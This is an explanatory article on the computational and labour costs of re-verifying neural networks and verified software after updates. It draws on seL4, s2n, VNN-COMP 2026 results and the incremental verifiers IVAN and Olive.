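# The cost of re-verifying AI systems after each retraining or update

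## What an update does to a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or neural network behaves correctly on every input in some set, not just the inputs someone has tested. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code, and since the late 2010s researchers have built tools that do the same for neural networks. The guarantee applies only to one version of the source code or one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a network computes. If someone edits the code or retrains the network, the old guarantee doesn't cover the new version. Establishing it again is called re-verification, and a system that changes every week needs it every week.

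A specification states precisely what a program or network must do. A proof is a machine-checkable argument that the program or network meets its specification. A certificate is a stored record of a proof, which a checking program can confirm without repeating the search that found the proof. An update is any change to the deployed system, such as rounding the weights, retraining from scratch, or editing code.

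Finding a proof means searching among possible arguments, many of which lead nowhere. Checking a proof takes less work, because it only requires following one recorded argument and confirming each step. Much of the hope for re-verifying an updated network with little computation rests on this difference.

### How a verifier proves something about a network

A network's specification usually has two parts, an input region and an output condition. The region might contain every version of a photograph in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount, and the condition might be that the network still assigns the right label. This case is called local robustness, which *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a proof that the condition holds for all outputs the network can produce from a region around one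 given input.

Most of the research concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and adds a constant to get a sum s. It then outputs ReLU(s) = max(s, 0), which is s if s is positive and zero otherwise.

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(−x)
- y = h1 + h2

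The input region is every x from −1 to 1, and the output condition is y ≤ 1.5. This network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and the specification holds. The verifier has to prove that from the weights alone.

The analyser is the part of a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs. The simplest kind passes intervals through the network. Here the sum entering each hidden neuron lies between −1 and 1. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this bound doesn't prove the property. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic allows h1 and h2 to both equal 1, although one of them is always 0.

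Das and colleagues trace most of this looseness to unstable neurons, whose input interval extends on both sides of zero. A stable neuron's interval lies on one side of zero, so throughout the region the neuron either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero, and ReLU loses no precision. Both neurons in the example are unstable. In a deep network, each unstable neuron adds some looseness, which compounds from layer to layer. Better analysers track relations between neurons as well as their ranges, which tightens the bounds but takes more computation.

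An analyser like this is sound, meaning that any specification it reports as holding does hold. It is also incomplete, since it can fail to prove something true, as it just did. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample (an input in the region that violates the output condition) if it has enough time.

Verifiers usually achieve completeness with branch and bound. The verifier splits the problem into cases, runs the analyser on each, and splits again wherever the bounds are still too loose. Suppose it splits the example on neuron h2. If h2 is inactive, x lies between 0 and 1, h2 equals 0 and h1 is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If h2 is active, x lies between −1 and 0, h1 equals 0 and h2 is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. The two cases cover the whole region and both satisfy the condition, which completes the proof. The record of the splits is called a specification tree, which in this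 example has a root and two leaves.

The tree can become very large, because n unstable neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. Good verifiers settle most of these in bulk, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "yes" answers have short evidence. Here "yes" means that a violation exists, and the evidence is the violating input, which anyone can run through the network. When no violation exists, there may be no short proof of that. A general method for producing short proofs would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory.

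If retraining changes the first neuron in the example to h1 = ReLU(1.1x), the bound on y without a split rises from 2 to 2.1. With the old split, the two cases give 1.1 and 1, both below 1.5, so the old tree still yields a proof once the analyser has recomputed the numbers. This works until the weight reaches 1.5. At 1.6, the input x = 1 gives y = 1.6, so the specification is false and no proof exists. The amount of change the old tree can tolerate depends on the margin by which the original proof succeeded.

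### What a certificate holds, and what checking it costs

The verifier Marabou, which Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended to produce certificates, stores the tree of splits with a short list of multipliers for each leaf. The checker confirms that every split covers both states of a neuron. At each leaf, it multiplies the network's equations by the stored numbers, adds them up, and confirms that the resulting equation has no solution within the variables' bounds. One leaf in the paper's example yields −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, where x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b₂ is at least 0. The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it never equals zero and the case cannot occur. The verifier needed a solver to find the multipliers, but checking them takes a few lines of arithmetic. Because the margin is 2, this leaf's proof would still hold after a small change in the weights.

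*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), describes a more compact proof format that records only which neurons the verifier split on. It leaves out the weights, which the checker reads from the network's file, so a certificate could in principle be checked against new weights. The checker has to do more work, because it must solve an optimisation problem at every leaf of the proof tree. In tests on 16 networks of 27,000 to 1.7 million parameters, it certified 93.7% of the proofs from one verifier and 99.4% of those from another. On 54 problems that Marabou had also proved, its slowest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checker.

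The best figures on how much faster it is to check a proof than to find one come from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), which timed both tasks and then removed steps that the proofs did not need. The networks tested included ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions, and CORA, a set of image classifiers.

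| Benchmark | Finding (s) | Checking (s) | Finding, with trimming (s) | Checking, after trimming (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 266 | 66 | 295 | 8 |
| CORA | 1,278 | 1,633 | 1,583 | 266 |

These are averages per query. The finding times include queries that ended in a counterexample, while the checking times cover only proved ones, so the ratios are rough. Checking can still take longer than the search, as it did for CORA before the certificates were trimmed. Trimming reduced the average ACAS Xu certificate from about 302,000 sets of multipliers to about 53,000.

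Besides saving time, certificates protect against false guarantees, which bugs in a verifier can produce. Leading verifiers have some 20,000 lines of heavily optimised code, while Duong and colleagues' checker has about 800. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that, with certificates, engineers need to verify only the checker. Re-verification can therefore use a hurried or experimental search, or one that starts from an old proof, without weakening the guarantee, so long as the result passes the checker.

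### Which updates leave most of the proof standing

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) observe in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that a programmer's edit often changes only a small part of a large program. Most updates to a network change weights across one or many layers, so there may be no unchanged part whose proof can be reused as is. A new proof can still reuse some of the old one's structure, such as the choice of cases and sometimes the bounds on early layers. The table ranks common updates by how much of this structure can be reused.

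| Update | What changes | What can still serve |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to fewer digits, or pruning (setting some to zero) | Many weights, mostly by small amounts | The tree of case splits, with new bounds |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | The final weights only | All bounds before the last layer, and many of the splits |
| Fine-tuning every layer | All weights, by amounts that nobody fixed in advance | The splits, as a first guess |
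| Retraining from a new random start | All weights, with no relation to the old ones | The specification |
| New architecture | The neurons themselves | The specification, if inputs and outputs keep their meaning |

Some theory supports the top row. Ugare and colleagues prove that if an update moves the weights by less than a certain bound, the verifier's tree for the new network is identical to the old one. They also found that the trees stay similar after practical updates that exceed the bound, such as rounding, so a later search can start from the old tree. This does not extend to aggressive pruning, because setting a large weight to zero is a large change.

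The order of the first two rows is arguable. Unlike rounding, last-layer fine-tuning leaves the bounds on earlier layers unchanged. But it can change the output by any amount, so the verifier's old splits, which were chosen to tighten a bound on the old output, may help less. A light pass of full fine-tuning to correct a few errors may change the weights little more than rounding does, while a long run on new data may leave little of the old proof to reuse.

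The sharpest drop comes with retraining from a new random start, even when the new network has the same architecture, training data and accuracy. A specification tree identifies neurons by position. For example, it might split on the second neuron in the first layer, then on the ninth in the third. The new network has neurons in the same positions, so a verifier can still apply the old tree. But whether the splits help depends on whether those neurons do the same jobs as before, and nothing in training ensures that they do. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 200 neurons has 200! such orderings, a 375-digit number, and the random starting weights influence which one training ends up near.

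If reordering were the only difference, one could try to match the neurons up again. Two networks can also reach the same function by different routes, with neurons that have no counterparts. Here is a second network with one input and two hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(x + 1)
- y = 2·h1 − h2 + 1

The updated network also computes the absolute value of x for x between −1 and 1. The old tree splits on h2, but in this network the sum entering h2 ranges from 0 to 2, so h2 is stable and the split leaves the whole region in one case. The interval bound on y in that case is 3, twice the permitted value. A proof by intervals is still possible, but it needs three cases instead of the first network's two, with cuts at x = 0 and x = 0.5.

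### What verifiers handle in 2026

All of this assumes that the first proof was feasible. The best public record of what is feasible is the annual competition for network verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The limit is 20 seconds for a set of small sentence classifiers, 100 for several sets of image classifiers, 116 for ACAS Xu, and up to 480 for traffic-sign recognition.

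The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. It returned a proof in 1,982 of them and a counterexample in 1,182. The total somewhat overstates the field's ability, because 1,080 of the instances concern the sentence classifiers, which have about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. It solved 91% of the rest.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The networks range from about a hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet-16, an image classifier. The winner proved all 18 specifications for VGGNet-16, though some of them allow changes to only a few pixels. It settled only 123 of 200 instances (61.5%) for two vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models and have just 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The largest language models with published sizes have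 around a trillion parameters, several thousand times as many as VGGNet-16 and more than ten million times as many as those transformers.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is a poor test of that, because its designers removed most instances with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, the organisers scored ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. The fourth-place tool had 94 incorrect answers, the winner had one, and the runner-up, built with an AI coding assistant, had none. A certificate for each claimed proof would resolve such doubts, and requiring certificates is a longer-term goal of the organisers.

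A longer time limit also lets a verifier complete more proofs, but never all of them. One team ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness specifications for six image classifiers that it had trained specifically to be easy to verify, allowing 1,000 seconds for each specification. About 5% still timed out overall, and 14% did for one of the classifiers. An organisation that wanted a full set of answers would face those hard cases again after every retraining.

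### The cost of one update

The cost of keeping a guarantee through one update is a sum of three terms:

cost of an update = checking + new proof work + review of the specification

After an update, a verifier can recheck the parts of the old proof that may still hold, such as the two leaves of the first example after its weight rose to 1.1. It needs new proof work for cases whose bounds have become too loose, or a complete search if nothing carries over. Time spent rechecking can reduce the new work, but reusing the old proof can also take longer than starting over. After retraining from a new random start, the verifier spends time trying the old tree and then still has to do nearly all the work of a fresh proof.

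The third term arises because a proof shows only that a network meets its specification, and an update can make the specification wrong. Isac and colleagues and Ugare and colleagues measure the computation but do not estimate this term. It depends more on the purpose of an update than on its size. Engineers who round the weights of a collision-avoidance network can keep the old specification unchanged. If they instead add a sixth advisory to the five that ACAS Xu has, people who understand air traffic have to decide in which situations the new advisory is correct, however fast the verifier runs.

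## What maintaining proofs of ordinary software has cost

Programmers have maintained large proofs of ordinary software since 2009, long enough to show which updates take little work to re-verify and which take a lot. The longest record comes from seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported in *seL4* that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and that proving it correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Nine person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Designing, specifying and coding the kernel took about two and a half person-years.

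The proof establishes that the C code always behaves as the specification describes. Engineers wrote it in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step, but people have to supply most of the argument. After every commit (a saved change to the code or proofs), an automated suite rechecks the proofs and identifies the parts that no longer hold. Checking therefore takes little labour, and most of the work of an update is repairing those parts.

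### What re-proving seL4 cost

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) gives the effort for several changes:

| Change | What it touched | Effort to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small optimisation | One place in the code; about a day to write | 2–3 person-days |
| New system call that runs a few existing calls together | New code; a day to design and write | Under a person-week |
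| Fast route for messages between programs | A separate, heavily optimised path | 5 person-months |
| Redesigned scheduler | Almost every interaction with the scheduler | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code, but basic rules about access rights | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype's code changed, and another 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |

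The amount of code changed is a poor guide to the effort of re-verifying it. The work on interrupts and page tables changed or added code equal to about half of the existing prototype, and re-verification took 32% of the time already spent on proofs. Reply capabilities affected less than a tenth as much code but took 17% of the original effort. The two percentages have slightly different baselines, but reply capabilities took roughly five times as much effort per line.

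Invariants explain most of the difference. An invariant is a property that must hold before and after every kernel operation, such as "every thread in the ready queue can run". Engineers have to prove it for the whole kernel, including code unrelated to the queue, because a stray write to memory anywhere could corrupt the queue. With I invariants and F operations, there are about I × F facts to prove. Adding an operation means proving I more facts, and adding or changing an invariant means proving F facts.

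Capabilities are tokens that give a program the right to use some object, and the kernel originally created and deleted them only under controlled conditions. Reply capabilities appear whenever a program receives a message that needs an answer, and disappear after one use. Adding them broke several invariants, and some conditions that the old proof relied on were false on the new code paths. The team had to write special-case proofs or change invariants and re-prove them for the whole kernel.

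I and F both tend to grow with a system, so costs can rise faster than the system's size. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports a consistent quadratic relationship between the size of a formal statement and the size of its proof. seL4's proofs had passed a million lines by 2021, according to *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021), though much of that growth came from new security properties and processor types.

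### How the cost of proof slows change

On the project's mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) described updating the proofs as significant but sustainable work, and called predicting the effort "a bit of a black art". The team also limited this work by trying to pick changes that suited the existing design and by leaving some experimental features unverified on a separate branch. The figures in the table therefore understate the work a team would face if it had to accept every change.

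This caution makes the verified kernel slower. In 2014 it needed 227 processor cycles to pass a short message, while the fastest unverified version needed 188. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* identifies no fundamental obstacle to verifying the extra optimisations. But the gains were small and the optimisations differed for each new generation of processors, so re-verifying them all wasn't worth the effort.

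For larger features the delay can last years. seL4's support for mixed-criticality systems lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor, with a strict limit on how much time each can take. In *Adapting to demand*, a 2020 talk at the HCSS conference, Matthew Brecknell of the seL4 team explained that this feature complicates both scheduling and communication between programs, the two main jobs of a microkernel. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) already listed real-time scheduling among the kernel's recent additions. The seL4 Foundation announced a proof of functional correctness for the mixed-criticality version in *seL4 News* in 2026, and only for RISC-V processors, with 64-bit Arm to follow. The team had other work during those nine years, so the delay doesn't show how much labour the proof took. But anyone who needed the feature before then had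 to run an unverified kernel.

A guarantee can also lapse because nobody renews it. The seL4 team once computed an upper limit on how long the kernel could take to respond to an interrupt. Sillitoe (2026) judges that later development made the original analysis "completely meaningless". Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that Arm also stopped publishing the instruction timings the analysis depended on. Heiser's group has since redone the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors.

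### Proofs that rerun on every commit

The proofs for Amazon's s2n took much less work. s2n is an open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and Amazon uses it in many of its services. Galois, a formal verification company, worked on proofs for three parts of it: HMAC, which authenticates messages; a random number generator; and the handshake that opens a connection. The HMAC and random-number proofs took about three months each, and the handshake proof took eight.

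Since November 2016, Amazon's build system has rerun these proofs whenever someone submits a change, just as it reruns ordinary tests. In about the first year it ran them 956 times, and people had to update the proofs by hand three times, each time finishing before the code review did. That ratio somewhat overstates how well the proofs held up as the code changed, because many of the runs followed changes to code that the proofs didn't cover. Even so, three repairs in a year is a small burden for a library under active development.

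The method accounts for much of this. A tool called the Software Analysis Workbench runs each C function with symbols in place of actual values, which yields a formula for everything the function computes. A solver then tries to prove that this formula always gives the same result as the specification. If a programmer rewrites the function's body, the tool derives a new formula and the solver tries again, usually without any change to the proof script. Adding an argument to the function requires an edit to the script, usually a minor one.

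The engineers gave up some coverage in exchange. The tool can only handle data of a fixed size, so the build system checks HMAC with six hash functions, three key lengths and six message lengths, or 108 combinations. Messages can be up to 16,000 bytes long, and checking every length on each commit would take too much time. The result covers far more cases than testing but is weaker than seL4's proof, which holds for every input.

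The engineers also designed the s2n proofs to need little maintenance, after several earlier attempts to verify s2n had failed. Some needed too much attention from developers whenever the code changed, and others relied on automatic tools that couldn't handle a problem of that size. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill write in *Formal Methods at Scale* that such proofs need careful initial design but can then often rerun automatically. With enough automation, even the initial effort becomes easier to predict. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* describes how one engineer and two interns at Amazon specified and verified 171 entry points of another library, AWS C Common, in 24 weeks, compared with the 25 they had predicted.

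Galois warns in *Proofs Should Repair Themselves*, however, that automated tools typically can't re-establish a proof once programmers restructure the code beyond a certain point, even if the new code has no defects. An expert then has to rebuild the proof's internal structure by hand. Companies that depend on such proofs keep experts alongside their programmers to do this, an arrangement that Galois argues cannot scale.

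### Testing the conditions on a retrained network

Together, the two projects suggest that proofs take little work to maintain when changes are local, modules hide their internals behind stable interfaces, automation handles small edits, and specifications change more slowly than code. A retrained neural network meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Locality is the hardest to satisfy, because a commit usually edits a few functions, while training adjusts every weight that the engineers haven't frozen. In a network whose layers are fully connected, changing one weight in the first layer can alter a neuron's output, which feeds every neuron in the second layer, so the change can spread through all the later layers. Retraining is therefore more like adding reply capabilities to seL4 than making a small optimisation, because almost every fact in the old proof depends on numbers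 that have changed. The seL4 team could also reject a change that would break too many invariants, whereas engineers who retrain a network can limit how far the weights move but don't choose the individual changes.

Networks have an advantage over programs here because sufficiently small changes to the weights have small effects on the output, whereas even a small code edit can have a large effect. While verifying seL4, the team found a check that was useless because it compared a value from the interrupt controller with NULL instead of 0xFF, the value that means "no interrupt". In a deep network, an old proof may hold only for tiny weight changes, because each layer can magnify their effect. Even so, the size of a weight change is a much better guide to how much work re-verification is likely to take than the number of lines in a code edit.

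Modules help because a proof about one part of a program can rely on the specification of another part and ignore its code. The s2n proof of HMAC simply assumes that the hash functions meet their specifications. A programmer can rewrite a hash function for speed without touching the HMAC proof, so long as the assumption remains true. Heiser works out how much modules could save in principle. If verifying a system with a specification of size n takes effort proportional to n², then verifying k equal modules separately takes

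k × (n/k)² = n²/k.

Splitting a system into ten modules would ideally cut the verification work to a tenth. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the specification of the whole system, and notes that seL4 has little internal modularity. Interfaces also save work only while they stay the same. Klein and Kolanski warn that a change that breaks an interface can require a lot of work. They give mixed-criticality features and support for several processor cores as cases where abstraction was hard to apply.

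Unlike the modules of verified software, a neural network's layers have no specification of what each must pass to the next, and training adjusts them together. An engineer can compute bounds on the values passed between layers and treat those bounds as an interface, but ordinary training does not constrain the next version to stay within them. The natural place for an interface is at the boundary of the whole network, where conventional code can check or limit its outputs.

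The quadratic rule doesn't apply to neural networks either, because the length of a network's proof depends mainly on how many cases the solver has to split the problem into. A specification for ACAS Xu needs only a few inequalities, yet Isac and colleagues' certificates for it contained hundreds of thousands of sets of multipliers.

Verification is more automated for neural networks than for most software. The verifier finds the proof itself, so engineers have no proof script to repair and can run the same command on every new version. Verification of s2n is almost as automated, while people have to write seL4's proofs.

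When the automation fails, though, the owner of a network has fewer options. An expert who understands why a piece of code works can write the missing steps of its proof, but people usually don't understand a large network's weights well enough to supply the steps a verifier failed to find. The owner can pay for more machine time, try another verifier, or retrain the network to make it easier to verify.

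Counterexamples are also harder to deal with in networks. A programmer can often fix a few lines without changing the rest of the code. The usual remedy for a network is more training, which is itself an update and may break specifications that held before. Verified software also needs fewer updates, because programmers no longer have to fix bugs in the verified code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* page records no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009. People often retrain networks because they have new data or want better performance, and they would still have those reasons if the network were verified.

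The condition on specifications carries over best to neural networks. The standard that defines HMAC was revised only once between 2002 and 2018, and the revision did not change the function. seL4's specification was less stable. To prove that the kernel keeps data confidential, the team had to remove places where the specification allowed more than one behaviour, and then update the existing proofs. This took 18.5 person-months, although the C code hardly changed. A network's specification mentions only inputs and outputs, so it can stay the same through any number of retrainings. Such specifications are stable partly because they cover so little. A robustness specification for an image classifier covers only small regions around chosen images, while seL4's specification describes the kernel's behaviour in every situation.

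### Machine time instead of experts

Because the specification can stay fixed and a solver finds the proof, re-verifying a network mostly takes computation. In the test of 60,000 robustness specifications, the roughly 3,000 cases that timed out used 3 million seconds, or about 35 days of machine time. A hundred machines could run them in a little over eight hours, but a hundred engineers could not have re-verified reply capabilities in four days. Experts are also scarce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's, though AI systems have begun to do some of that work.

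Computation is easier to buy, but the owner of a retrained network may have to pay for nearly all of it again after each retraining. After most commits to s2n, the proofs reran in about ten minutes without human work. A network verifier that starts from scratch repeats its whole search after every update.

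## Restarting the search from the old network's proof

After a small update, the old network's specification tree may still suit the new network. Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN that stores the tree from the old proof and starts the new search from it. IVAN works with any verifier that uses branch and bound.

The time a search takes depends mostly on how many times the verifier calls the analyser. In IVAN's tests on image classifiers, each call meant solving linear programs. Choosing the next neuron to split on takes little time by comparison.

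### How IVAN reuses a tree

The paper's worked example is a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and four ReLU neurons, r1 to r4. The specification requires the output o to satisfy o + 14 ≥ 0. For each case, the analyser computes a lower bound on o + 14, and a bound of zero or more proves the case. The first call, on the whole input region, gives −7, which is inconclusive, so the verifier splits on r1. After four splits the tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves, and the analyser has proved every leaf. The verifier called the analyser once per node.

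An update then changes the weights. A fresh search on the new network builds the same tree with different numbers, which takes another nine calls. IVAN can instead start at the five old leaves. It skips the four internal nodes, assuming that cases too coarse to prove for the old network are probably too coarse for the new one. In the example, the proof succeeds at all five leaves, so reuse takes five calls.

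Starting from the old tree cannot produce a false guarantee. Every split covers both states of a neuron, so the leaves together cover every input, whatever the weights are. If the analyser can't prove some leaf for the new network, the verifier splits it further. The search always ends, because no path through the tree can split the same neuron twice. An unsuitable old tree therefore only wastes time.

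To save more than this, IVAN works out which of the old splits were worth making. It scores a split on neuron r at node n by the smaller of the two improvements in the bound:

I(n, r) = min(LB(left child) − LB(n), LB(right child) − LB(n))

Suppose a node has a bound of −7 and its children have bounds of −6.9 and −3. The score is only 0.1, because the verifier has to prove both children and the first is hardly easier than the parent. IVAN averages the scores over all the nodes where the verifier split on r to get an observed score for the neuron.

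IVAN then prunes each split whose score is at or below a threshold θ. It keeps the subtree under the child whose bound is closer to the parent's, since the splits there are more likely to suit the parent too, and deletes the other subtree. In the example, the split on r1 achieved little. Removing it deletes a branch with two leaves and leaves a tree with three. The analyser proves all three leaves for the new network, which takes three calls instead of nine.

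Pruning is a gamble, and some of the remaining leaves may turn out to be too coarse. IVAN then has to choose new splits, and it mixes the verifier's usual estimate H of how useful a split will be with the score observed on the old network:

new score = α · H(n, r) + (1 − α) · (observed score of r − θ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the usual estimate. When Ugare and colleagues tried a range of values for reordering alone on one network, α = 0.25 worked best. That setting gives results from the old network's proof three times as much weight as the estimate.

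### Why plain reuse saves less than half the calls

A tree in which every split makes two children has one more leaf than internal nodes, so a tree of n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves. If an update leaves the tree unchanged, a fresh search takes n calls and plain reuse takes (n + 1)/2. The speed-up in calls is therefore 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2. It is 1.8 for the nine-node example. For a tree of 345 nodes, reuse still takes 173 calls.

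The paper's cost theorem covers the general case. If the search starts from a tree of S nodes and ends with a tree of F nodes, and splitting costs nothing, then

calls = F − (S − 1)/2

Setting S = F = n gives the result above. Saving a larger share of the calls on a specification that still holds requires a smaller final tree, and pruning is meant to produce one. On one specification for a digit classifier, pruning cut a tree of 345 nodes to 28, and IVAN finished after 14 calls. The time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speed-up and the largest in the study.

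The formula also shows when reusing the old tree takes more calls than a fresh search. A fresh search that ends with G nodes needs G calls, so reuse saves calls only if it makes the final tree larger by fewer than (S − 1)/2 nodes. For a starting tree of 301 nodes, that limit is 150. Reuse can exceed the limit when an update makes the specification easier to prove. If one call would now settle the whole problem, a verifier that starts from all the old leaves makes 151 calls.

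### How far the last layer can move

The bound that Ugare and colleagues prove for small weight changes covers updates to the last layer only, such as the fine-tuning that adapts a trained network to a new task. The tree gives the same result on the new network as on the old one if

δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

Here δ is the size of the weight change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. LB is the lowest bound among the tree's leaves, which is the margin by which the proof succeeded. C lists the coefficients that turn the outputs into that margin, and η is the analyser's upper bound on the length of the vector entering the last layer.

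Changing the last layer by δ moves the vector of outputs by at most δ · η, and so moves the margin by at most ‖C‖ · δ · η. If this bound is no larger than the margin by which the proof succeeded, the specification still holds.

Take a classifier that has to score the right label above one particular wrong label. C then contains a 1 and a −1, so ‖C‖ = √2. With LB = 0.6 and η = 20,

δ ≤ 0.6 / (1.414 × 20) ≈ 0.021

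If only one weight changes, it can move by up to 0.021. A last layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,000 weights. If they all move by the same amount, each can move by up to 0.021/√1,000, or about 0.0007.

That limit is small, but some updates fit within it. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding them to 16-bit integers moves each by at most 0.000015, well inside the limit. Rounding to 8 bits moves each by up to 0.004, and typically by about 0.002, which exceeds the limit. Even then the tree may still work, because the theorem assumes that every change pushes the margin in the worst direction, and rounding errors partly cancel.

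If an update is within the limit, an engineer who had stored LB and η could skip the analyser and just measure the weight change. But the theorem doesn't cover changes to earlier layers, and it applies only to plain reuse, where the saving in calls stays below a factor of two. Ugare and colleagues leave a theory of the full method, with pruning and reordering, to future work.

### What IVAN achieved on rounded networks

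The tests used five image classifiers and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. Two classifiers read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and three sort small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each classifier, the team verified between 56 and 100 robustness specifications, rounded the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, and verified the rounded network both from scratch and with IVAN. In a separate stress test, they changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives IVAN's speed-up over verifying from scratch, so a figure below 1 means IVAN was slower.

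| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, basic | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

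Ugare and colleagues report a geometric mean speed-up for rounded networks of 2.4 times for the image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu. Measured by total time, the ACAS Xu speed-up was 9.5 times with 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times with 8-bit rounding. Every network in the table gained more from 16-bit rounding than from 8-bit, as one would expect if the old tree suits a smaller change better.

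Nearly all the time saved came from a few hard specifications. For the fully connected digit classifier with 16-bit weights, 86 specifications needed trees of five nodes or fewer, and IVAN cut their total time only from 19 seconds to 18. Another 12 needed larger trees, and their total time fell from 160 seconds to 23. This pattern is useful for re-verification because the hard cases take up most of the verification time.

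The team also ran the parts of the method separately. Plain reuse gave speed-ups between 1.02 and 2.51 with 16-bit weights and between 0.75 and 1.27 with 8-bit weights. A speed-up can exceed the limit of 2 because that limit counts calls on an unchanged tree, while calls can differ in length and a search stops early if it finds a counterexample. Reordering alone, which searched from scratch using the old scores, beat plain reuse in nine of the ten comparisons, so knowing which neurons had been worth splitting was usually more useful than having the old tree.

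With random changes of 10%, IVAN was slower than a fresh search on four of the five networks, and on the convolutional digit classifier it was already slower at 5%. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change disturbs a network more than practical updates such as rounding, pruning and fine-tuning do. But they measured speed-ups only for rounding and random changes, so their results give little evidence of how well IVAN would work after a long training run on new data.

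### Finding broken specifications sooner

IVAN does not rank its leaves by priority. The order makes no difference when the specification still holds, because the verifier has to prove every leaf. But when the update has broken the specification, one counterexample ends the search, and the verifier can find it sooner by starting with the leaves most likely to contain one. Olive, a tool that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (2025), searches in this order.

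Olive ranks the old leaves by their depth and their bound on the old network, both already stored in the tree. A low bound means the case was close to violating the specification. A deep leaf is a narrow case, for which the analyser's bounds are tighter, so a candidate counterexample found there is more likely to be real. The two criteria can conflict because each split tends to raise the bound. The greedy version of Olive sorts by depth and uses the bound to break ties. In the paper's first example, it finds a counterexample on its first call, while IVAN takes three calls.

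The greedy version does badly when the new network differs from the old one in a way that makes the old tree misleading. The balanced version therefore treats the leaves like slot machines with unknown payouts. It gives each case a reward that rises with depth and with how far the bound lies below zero, then adds a bonus for cases it has seldom visited. In a second example, where the old tree points to the wrong branch, the greedy version needs six calls and the balanced version four. In tests on 375 instances, the balanced version worked better with rewards based only on the bound than with rewards based only on depth, so sorting by depth may not be the best choice for the greedy version either.

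The main experiment had 1,445 instances, drawn from five networks with 512 to 6,756 neurons. The team rounded or pruned these networks to make 15 updated ones, and gave each tool 1,000 seconds per instance. IVAN's average speed-up over a fresh search ranged from 1.6 to 3.6 times across the updated networks. Olive's ranged from 1.75 to 35 times for the greedy version and from 1.7 to 36 for the balanced version, and both versions beat IVAN on 14 of the 15 networks. The two highest averages for each version came from digit classifiers with 12% of their weights pruned, and most of the others were between 2 and 6.

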